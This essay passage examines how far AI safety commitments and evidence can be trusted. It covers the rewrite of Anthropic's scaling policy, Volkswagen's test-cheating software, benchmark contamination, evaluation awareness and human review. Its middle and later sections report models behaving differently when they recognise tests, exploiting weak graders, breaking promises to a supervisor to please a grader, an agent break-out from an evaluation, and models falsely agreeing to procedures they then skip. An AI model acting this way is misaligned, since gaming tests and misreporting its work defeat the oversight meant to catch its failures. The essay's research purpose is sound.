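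Karnofsky also argues that people who have to carry out a requirement they think unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. Even reasonable-sounding goals can misdirect effort. The ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a fairly good bet, but worries that the company may have neglected many duller improvements that would have made it safer against a wider range of attacks.

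Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial. Blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, was ambitious and achievable. It needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal helped to secure it. Even so, he isn't sure that the goal deserved all the effort. Protection against states was a different kind of target, because the policy's writers had asked what would make the risk low without first asking what a company could do.

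Version 3.0 divides the functions of the old thresholds among three parts. The industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risk low, the Risk Reports estimate how high it is now, and the Roadmap sets goals that the company thinks it can reach. The company can now admit that the risk is high without committing itself to a pause, which should make the admission easier.

The argument is strongest on the pressure, because a company that judges its own model and bears the consequences of the verdict has an obvious conflict of interest. But reducing those consequences is only one remedy. Anthropic could also have kept them and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures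 for reviewing its Risk Reports. That is a reason to introduce outside judges gradually, but it doesn't make the company's own judgement more reliable.

The evidence on what motivates a company is also thin. Anthropic's best example is the classifiers, which it built under the old policy, when it had said that a launch depended on them. Karnofsky thinks the work was driven mainly by a shared understanding that leadership had publicly committed to the goal, and that the embarrassment of missing it would still be a strong incentive. He may be right, but in 2025 the company had both the public goal and the threat of a delay, so its success cannot show which mattered.

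### The case against version 3.0

Williams and Freund write that their reaction was rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Publishing a Risk Report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will not draw the same response. A pause would also have been a credible signal, because the company would have had to give something up.

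Critics also object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that some now trust its other commitments less. They worry that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argue that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff or to board approval for its most capable models, since neither depends on what competitors do. They also object that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

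They nevertheless prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it would not have kept. They had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exemption, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. They also value the new reporting on internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

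Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is harsher. It accepts that the reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but finds this worrying because the industry's strongest commitment still did not survive once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the month of the rewrite.

On 18 November 2026, a group of critics published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Signatories ranged from safety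 researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the count is evidence of wide distrust of the company but not of agreement on what it should do instead.

### Telling a repair from a weakening

Readers can seldom tell from the text of a revision whether a company has repaired a bad proxy or weakened an inconvenient one. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic made the change just before putting ASL-3 into operation that month. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The new footnote made the rule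 both clearer and easier to meet.

The removal of AI R&D-4 is similar. Anthropic had good reason to replace a threshold that it could judge only subjectively, but it could have made the trigger more reliable by choosing one that was easier to measure. Instead, it kept only a threshold at a higher level of capability. Version 3.4 concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The Risk Reports partly replace the missing affirmative case, and Anthropic has to write them whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

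Even a change to a technical definition can make it both better and more lenient. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared the pace of AI progress with that of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI. This better isolates the effect of automation, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach if progress had already sped up for other reasons. However, the company can now meet the threshold based on progress it expects, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

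The timing doesn't show which motive drove the rewrite either, because both are strongest when a rule is about to apply. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, which counts against the idea that Anthropic improvised it to avoid one unwelcome finding. But he also says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds with burdensome requirements within two years.

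The company's conduct under the new rules is better evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a share-sale filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Under the old policy, a similar finding that the threshold had been met would have required a pause or slowdown unless the company had the necessary security or used its exemption.

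As Karnofsky's argument predicts, the company reached the verdict early, based on a forecast, once the verdict had milder consequences. But the models had also become more capable, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by July. A company selling shares can also face lawsuits if it fails to disclose a serious known risk. One case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

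The consequences of meeting the threshold support the critics more. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding, and include ambitious security research, AI monitoring of all its critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. The company says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

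However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company therefore did not need the old promise to hold models back at some cost to itself. But that promise covered training as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls for slower development but still describes stopping or pausing it as infeasible and undesirable. A voluntary pause also ends when the company decides, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

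One goal in the Roadmap was for Anthropic to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. It had built an automated system and compared the results with those of outsiders who attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This goal required a real comparison and was much more demanding than an earlier goal of launching some research projects. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Finishing three months early could mean that the staff did well or that the goal was too easy.

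Outsiders could learn more if Anthropic still measured itself against the old rule. Each Risk Report could state which thresholds from version 2.2 the current models would have crossed, what safeguards that version would have required, and how far the actual safeguards fell short. A small gap, or one consisting mostly of measures that independent security experts considered impossible or useless, would support the claim that Anthropic was repairing the policy. A gap that included affordable measures the company had simply stopped working on would point to weakening. The report could also list every change to the policy since 2023, with the cost of complying before and after, because a company that only repairs its rules should sometimes make them more expensive to follow.

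Someone outside the company would have to check these answers against private data. This is currently difficult because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its outside reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could do this check without publishing trade secrets.

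## Using test scores as evidence of safety

Embedded evaluators would still rely heavily on test results, as does the item "Dangerous-capability score below the limit" on the invented release form. A test result supports such an item only if three things are true:

- The test measures the property that the item is about.
- The company tested the system that people will use.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.

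The tested system should be the released one, but it isn't always. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. The released version ranked around 30th.

The same model can behave differently once a customer adds tools, instructions or private data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that models often sit inside larger systems that benchmarks do not measure. A release form should therefore name the exact version tested, including its instructions, tools and filters, and say which changes require a new test.

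### Volkswagen: a car that recognised its test

American regulators used to test diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. The cars were allowed to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and Volkswagen's diesels passed. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, their software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, in which the steering wheel hardly moves, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

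The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road, using portable equipment and set routes. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, so a diesel could meet it on the road.

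The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. The company admitted to installing the test-cheating software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

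The West Virginia engineers did not know about the software when they compared the car's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in use, but the size of the difference was enough to give regulators a reason to investigate. The same comparison is harder for AI because somebody has to judge whether an answer was harmful, whereas an instrument can measure exhaust gas directly.

### Scores that overstate what a test measures

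An AI system can get a misleading score even if it does not recognise that it is being tested. If a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Contamination is often accidental, because developers train models on much of the public internet.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Flawed problems therefore lowered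 scores, while memorised solutions raised them.

SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, includes private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models had scored above 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the gap reflects harder tasks, so it does not measure contamination alone. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which found that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances. A developer's statement that it found no contamination therefore offers limited reassurance.

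Contamination can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. If a model has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous biological knowledge, its score goes up, and the developer may apply stricter safeguards than the model needs. If the model has memorised a bias test or a list of requests it should refuse, it looks safer than it is. Reviewers should worry most about contamination in tests where a high score earns approval.

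Selective reporting can mislead a reviewer even when every published score is accurate. Landgrebe and Smith cite research on Chatbot Arena showing that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If its developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checklist designers can guard against this by asking developers for the results of every run, including failures.

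Some safety benchmarks measure general ability more than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on standard ability tests, then measured how closely that score correlated with results on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for popular tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, but much lower for resistance to jailbreaks. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

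A property can be important despite a strong correlation, since a model that knows more may give fewer false answers. But the correlation does mean that a developer could improve the score without doing any safety work. In 2025, Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge by establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many models that did well on older truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure. If the form has an item for honesty, a test like MASK is better evidence than one that mostly tests factual knowledge.

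### How often models recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test does not help much if the system behaves differently while being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They measure it in several ways, which give very different figures.

The simplest way to check whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of chats and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. It reports each model's AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best, so later models may do better still.

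Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, because a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to succeed on its own. This reasoning assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The figures also depend on the test method. A fixed set of questions chosen for one model lowered another's score by as much as 0.08, and the source of the real conversations could change which model appeared most aware.

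Another approach is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. The count is a lower limit, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation company Apollo Research saw its highest rate yet in Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

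Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

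Evaluation awareness has already affected at least one review. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model's goals matched its developer's intentions, because the model appeared to recognise the test. A release form should treat "no assessment possible" as missing evidence, not as a pass.

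### What models do when they recognise one

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of tests and misclassifies 20% of real tasks as tests, which would give it an AUROC of 0.80. It cheats on 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. Testers will see it cheat on 2% of tasks, while users will see it cheat on 8%. The test understates the cheating rate fourfold, even though the model misclassifies one task in five.

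Whether real models behave like this is disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. cheema complains that the company published little or nothing about how far awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The test results would make the model look safer than it is if awareness made it more careful, and less safe if awareness made it more willing to experiment because nothing seemed to be at stake.

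*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

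peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used one honeypot. The added sentence may also have worked as a warning about cheating. But other results point the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, yet on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system it exploited the flaws. peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A reviewer who saw only the honeypot scores would have concluded that the newer model was far more honest.

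Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes reduce the difference between how it behaves in tests and in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor who can only send the model questions cannot make this adjustment.

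### Learning to please the grader

Training may teach a model to aim for high test scores, because in reinforcement learning an automated grader scores its attempts. A model can get high scores by doing what its developer wants or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Models of both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos:

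1. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
2. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish.

An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar change when they tested whether the model would falsify a report.

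A second version of the exercise checked whether this was just a growing willingness to follow any authority. It used trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. This increase was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. When the grader was not involved, the model's choices changed comparatively little between versions.

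These were unfinished versions of an older model, so the percentages do not describe any current product. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or it might teach the model that graders now reward honesty. The model could score well on an honesty test in either case. Scoring can also influence a model's behavior during a test. METR investigated the July 2026 break-out by OpenAI's agents and concluded that August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

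### Is the decay of tests inevitable?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, Issues in Science and Technology) argues that such problems are built into AI testing. It says the tests are "not external to the objects being measured", because the same companies and competitive pressures shape both the tests and the models. Developers organise their work around benchmarks, and the results feed back into training. A model can therefore adapt to a test without being instructed to, which is one form of adversarial Goodhart. Volkswagen, by contrast, needed engineers to study the emissions test and write software for it.

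Gasser and colleagues conclude that all metrics inevitably decay "under sufficient optimization pressure". They accept that harder questions, secret questions and frequent updates are necessary, but think these measures only delay the decay, so they also want tests to have expiry dates and regular reviews.

The word "sufficient" makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can say that a test still works only because the pressure on it has been too weak. The claim also omits how fast a test decays, which matters more to someone choosing one. A test that stays informative for ten years is a good basis for a checklist item, but one that lasts three months may stop being informative before the form is approved.

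Some tests have remained useful for years, and others have been improved after they failed. For most of a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and reused the same test images. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the researchers found little sign that years of competition had made the old ranking meaningless. The European Union added road tests to its emissions testing of new car models from 2017, and roadside measurements have since shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the later rules.

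Held-out tests, whose questions developers never see, weaken the process that Gasser and colleagues describe. A developer that receives only a pass or a fail learns at most one bit of information from each attempt, whereas publishing the questions lets it train on all of them. But secrecy makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outsiders could examine the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. A secret test therefore needs an independent reviewer who can see the questions.

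Held-out questions do not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a question as a test without having seen it before. The image classifiers that competed on ImageNet could not do this. The argument that tests become less informative over time is therefore stronger for tests of a modern model's behaviour than for tests of its knowledge.

The nearest equivalent of a road test for a model is to take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they had regenerated nine messages. These traces distort measurements of test awareness, but they do not prove that a model would recognise the conversation as a test. Tests built this way still look more promising than invented scenarios, and a developer can keep making new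 ones from recent conversations.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a system in real use avoids the need to imitate that use, and it covers far more cases than a test does. If a system gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Two engineers who together read 200 a day, as in the earlier example of an action rule, would need 150 working days, so a company with many users also needs automated screening.

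Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six questions:

- Does the system still work as intended?
- Is the service reliable?
- How do people interact with it, and are its outputs good?
- Is it secure against attack and misuse?
- Does it comply with laws and policies?
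- What are its wider effects on people?

A plan that would detect a crashed server but not an unfair hiring tool could satisfy a checklist item that reads only "Monitoring plan attached."

Rao and colleagues found no trusted common standard for monitoring deployed AI. Often nobody knows the right answer in a real case soon enough to tell whether the system was wrong. Companies that build on a model may not tell its developer what happens in use, and logs can contain private information. Careful monitoring also costs money, and competition discourages spending on it. Their report collects experts' views and published findings, so it shows which obstacles people consider important but does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

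Workshop participants named Goodhart's law as a challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. Pop-up surveys, for example, are easy to run, but mainly unhappy users may answer them. Models could also learn to satisfy a monitor, as they learn to satisfy a grader. But if a monitor covers all of a model's real use, its quality matters more than its secrecy. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching gains little from recognising such a monitor, because it would still have to find harmful behaviour that the monitor cannot detect.

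Monitoring cannot replace testing before release when a single failure could be catastrophic. For less severe harms, a company can release the system to a small group first and compare its behaviour there with its test results. The form could require the rate of harmful answers in the test and in a random sample of real conversations from the first month, along with the method used to judge both. A large gap would justify suspending the approval until someone finds the cause. The test could have been too easy, customers could be using the system in unexpected ways, or the model could have detected the test and behaved differently.

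## Approvals by human reviewers and reports by AI systems

Two items on the invented release form, "Human reviewer assigned" and "Release approval signed", record only that a company has appointed a reviewer. They don't show whether the reviewer had time to read a case, understood it or could have refused it. An AI system's report on a procedure it carried out has a similar weakness, because it may list skipped steps as completed.

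### What oversight rules ask for

The EU AI Act treats human oversight partly as a matter of design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
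- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could include it. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these do not apply yet.

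The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would rather see the reviewer's name, the decisions that person may take, the events that should make them step in, how to escalate a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

For some biometric systems, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person misses a fifth of false matches independently of the other, only 4% get past both. But if the same blurred photograph misleads both of them, the second check adds little.

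### Time for each case

Suppose an employer's AI hiring assistant makes 400 decisions a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but one reviewer working eight hours without a break has only 72 seconds per decision. The employer could hire two more reviewers, have one reviewer properly check a random 160 decisions, or accept a cursory look at all 400, and the compliance form would look the same in each case.

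The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has this problem with debt cases. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff attorneys have about four minutes to check a file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements. Law students who applied detailed written guidelines took 14 minutes a case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

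The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The audit shows that a court's approval can mean much less than a debtor would assume, though it doesn't prove that haste caused these mistakes.

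### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics would object to human review even if reviewers had more time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy emphasises | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token human is enough to satisfy it |
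| Human discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

The word "solely" creates a loophole similar to the one in New York's hiring law, since an agency can escape the restriction by adding somebody who approves everything. But Green mainly argues that even sincere reviewers cannot do what the policies require of them. London police judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often override risk-scoring tools, but typically to detain people who were recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong answers more.

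Green argues that human review is difficult because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, even though judging somebody else's prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm, because they make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but Green thinks the people who chose the system should have been held responsible.

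Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval after a public review. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the algorithm.

Much research supports the claim about reviewers' abilities, but some findings conflict with it. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems relies more on individual cases. The Detroit case shows how blame can shift, but nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a system if they could not promise human review.

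### What reviewers catch

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants decided alone. Others got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

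Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A manager who took these frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would have been mistaken.

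The task was artificial. Applicants in the hiring version had to add up numbers for five minutes, and participants earned only a few euros. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, still concluded from the result that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Studies of language models find that people tend to miss models' errors in the cases where human review is most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

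In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the step-by-step records of AI agents. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Speed and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a review works.

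Reviewers' beliefs about a system's accuracy also affect how carefully they check its work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs from a drafter that made errors 30% of the time. When they knew this, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so the numbers may not apply to people, though the same effect is plausible in people. A supplier's optimistic accuracy figure may therefore weaken the review meant to catch the system's errors.

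### When review helps

The best recent evidence for human review comes from the same Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that examines each legal requirement, recommends an answer and quotes the passage it relies on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and reduced the time spent on each requirement by 26%.

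Students with the assistant also caught more serious problems. When the court should have reduced the judgment, they noticed the problem 94% of the time, compared with 61% for students without help. There were only 18 such cases, however. Students with the assistant still accepted some wrong recommendations, but caught most of them.

The conditions were good, and a company that wants similar results would need to reproduce them:

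- The answer to each question was somewhere in the file, so a student could check a quotation faster than they could search 55 pages.
- Students had 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney had helped to design, and printed reference material.
- They had up to ten minutes a case, more than twice what court staff have.

When a student in the experiment ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. That would be dangerous on a real release form, which should leave them marked as unchecked.

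Hiring decisions are harder to review in this way. A reviewer can verify that an applicant has the required licence, but can't tell from the résumé alone whether a rejection was fair. Discrimination often shows up only in rejection rates across many applicants, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time could work carefully all year and never notice it.

The form of the help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. Some kinds of help were the most useful when the assistant was right but the most harmful when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Another kind improved accuracy when the assistant was right and made no difference when it was wrong, perhaps because the search results and evidence were still useful when the assistant's verdict was mistaken.

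A company can also ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before seeing the system's, which Green considers promising. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research showing that such measures reduce over-reliance but are less popular than easier screens. A company that picks its review software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

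However the review is designed, the company can plant known errors among the day's cases and count how many the reviewer catches. But a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Even so, the checklist item "Human reviewer assigned" would be much stronger if it required the company to report the number of cases per reviewer, the minutes available for each case, the result of the last planted-error test, and an example of a decision that the reviewer reversed.

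### When an AI system reports on its own work

Companies increasingly use AI systems to do the checking. In the May 2026 paper *The Compliance Gap*, Kwan Soo Shin compared six models' promises about what they would do with logs of the tools they used. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available.

In the main experiment, each model had to check 50 files one at a time. With the default wording, no model did so in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions.

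In other tasks, the models complied 97% of the time when the procedure was to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when it was to mask personal data before analysing it, even though the masking task offered no tool for taking a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the text a model produces, and a written reason improves that text, whereas masking the data first does not. The results fit this explanation, but the main experiments did not vary how the models were trained, so the pattern could have other causes. Whatever the cause, the pattern is awkward for checklists because the step the models carried out is the one that leaves a document for the auditor.

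The 0% figure depends partly on the instructions and tools the models were given. The paper gives "check these files" as the default wording, so some sessions may reflect a loose instruction more than a broken promise. When the instruction explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, though GPT-4o still never did. A single correction worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, and removing the batch-processing tools raised average compliance to 75%.

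The paper's nine human raters judged 29 pairs of sessions from the text alone. In 15 cases the model had followed the procedure, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. AI judges did better and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 33%. A scoring program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler version of the question. The raters were not experts, and auditors might do better.

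The paper goes further, arguing from a theorem in information theory that no reader could ever reliably detect the gap from text. The theorem does show that nobody can recover information the text doesn't contain, but not how much information about the gap the text contains, and the AI judges evidently found some.

### Logs and mechanical blocks

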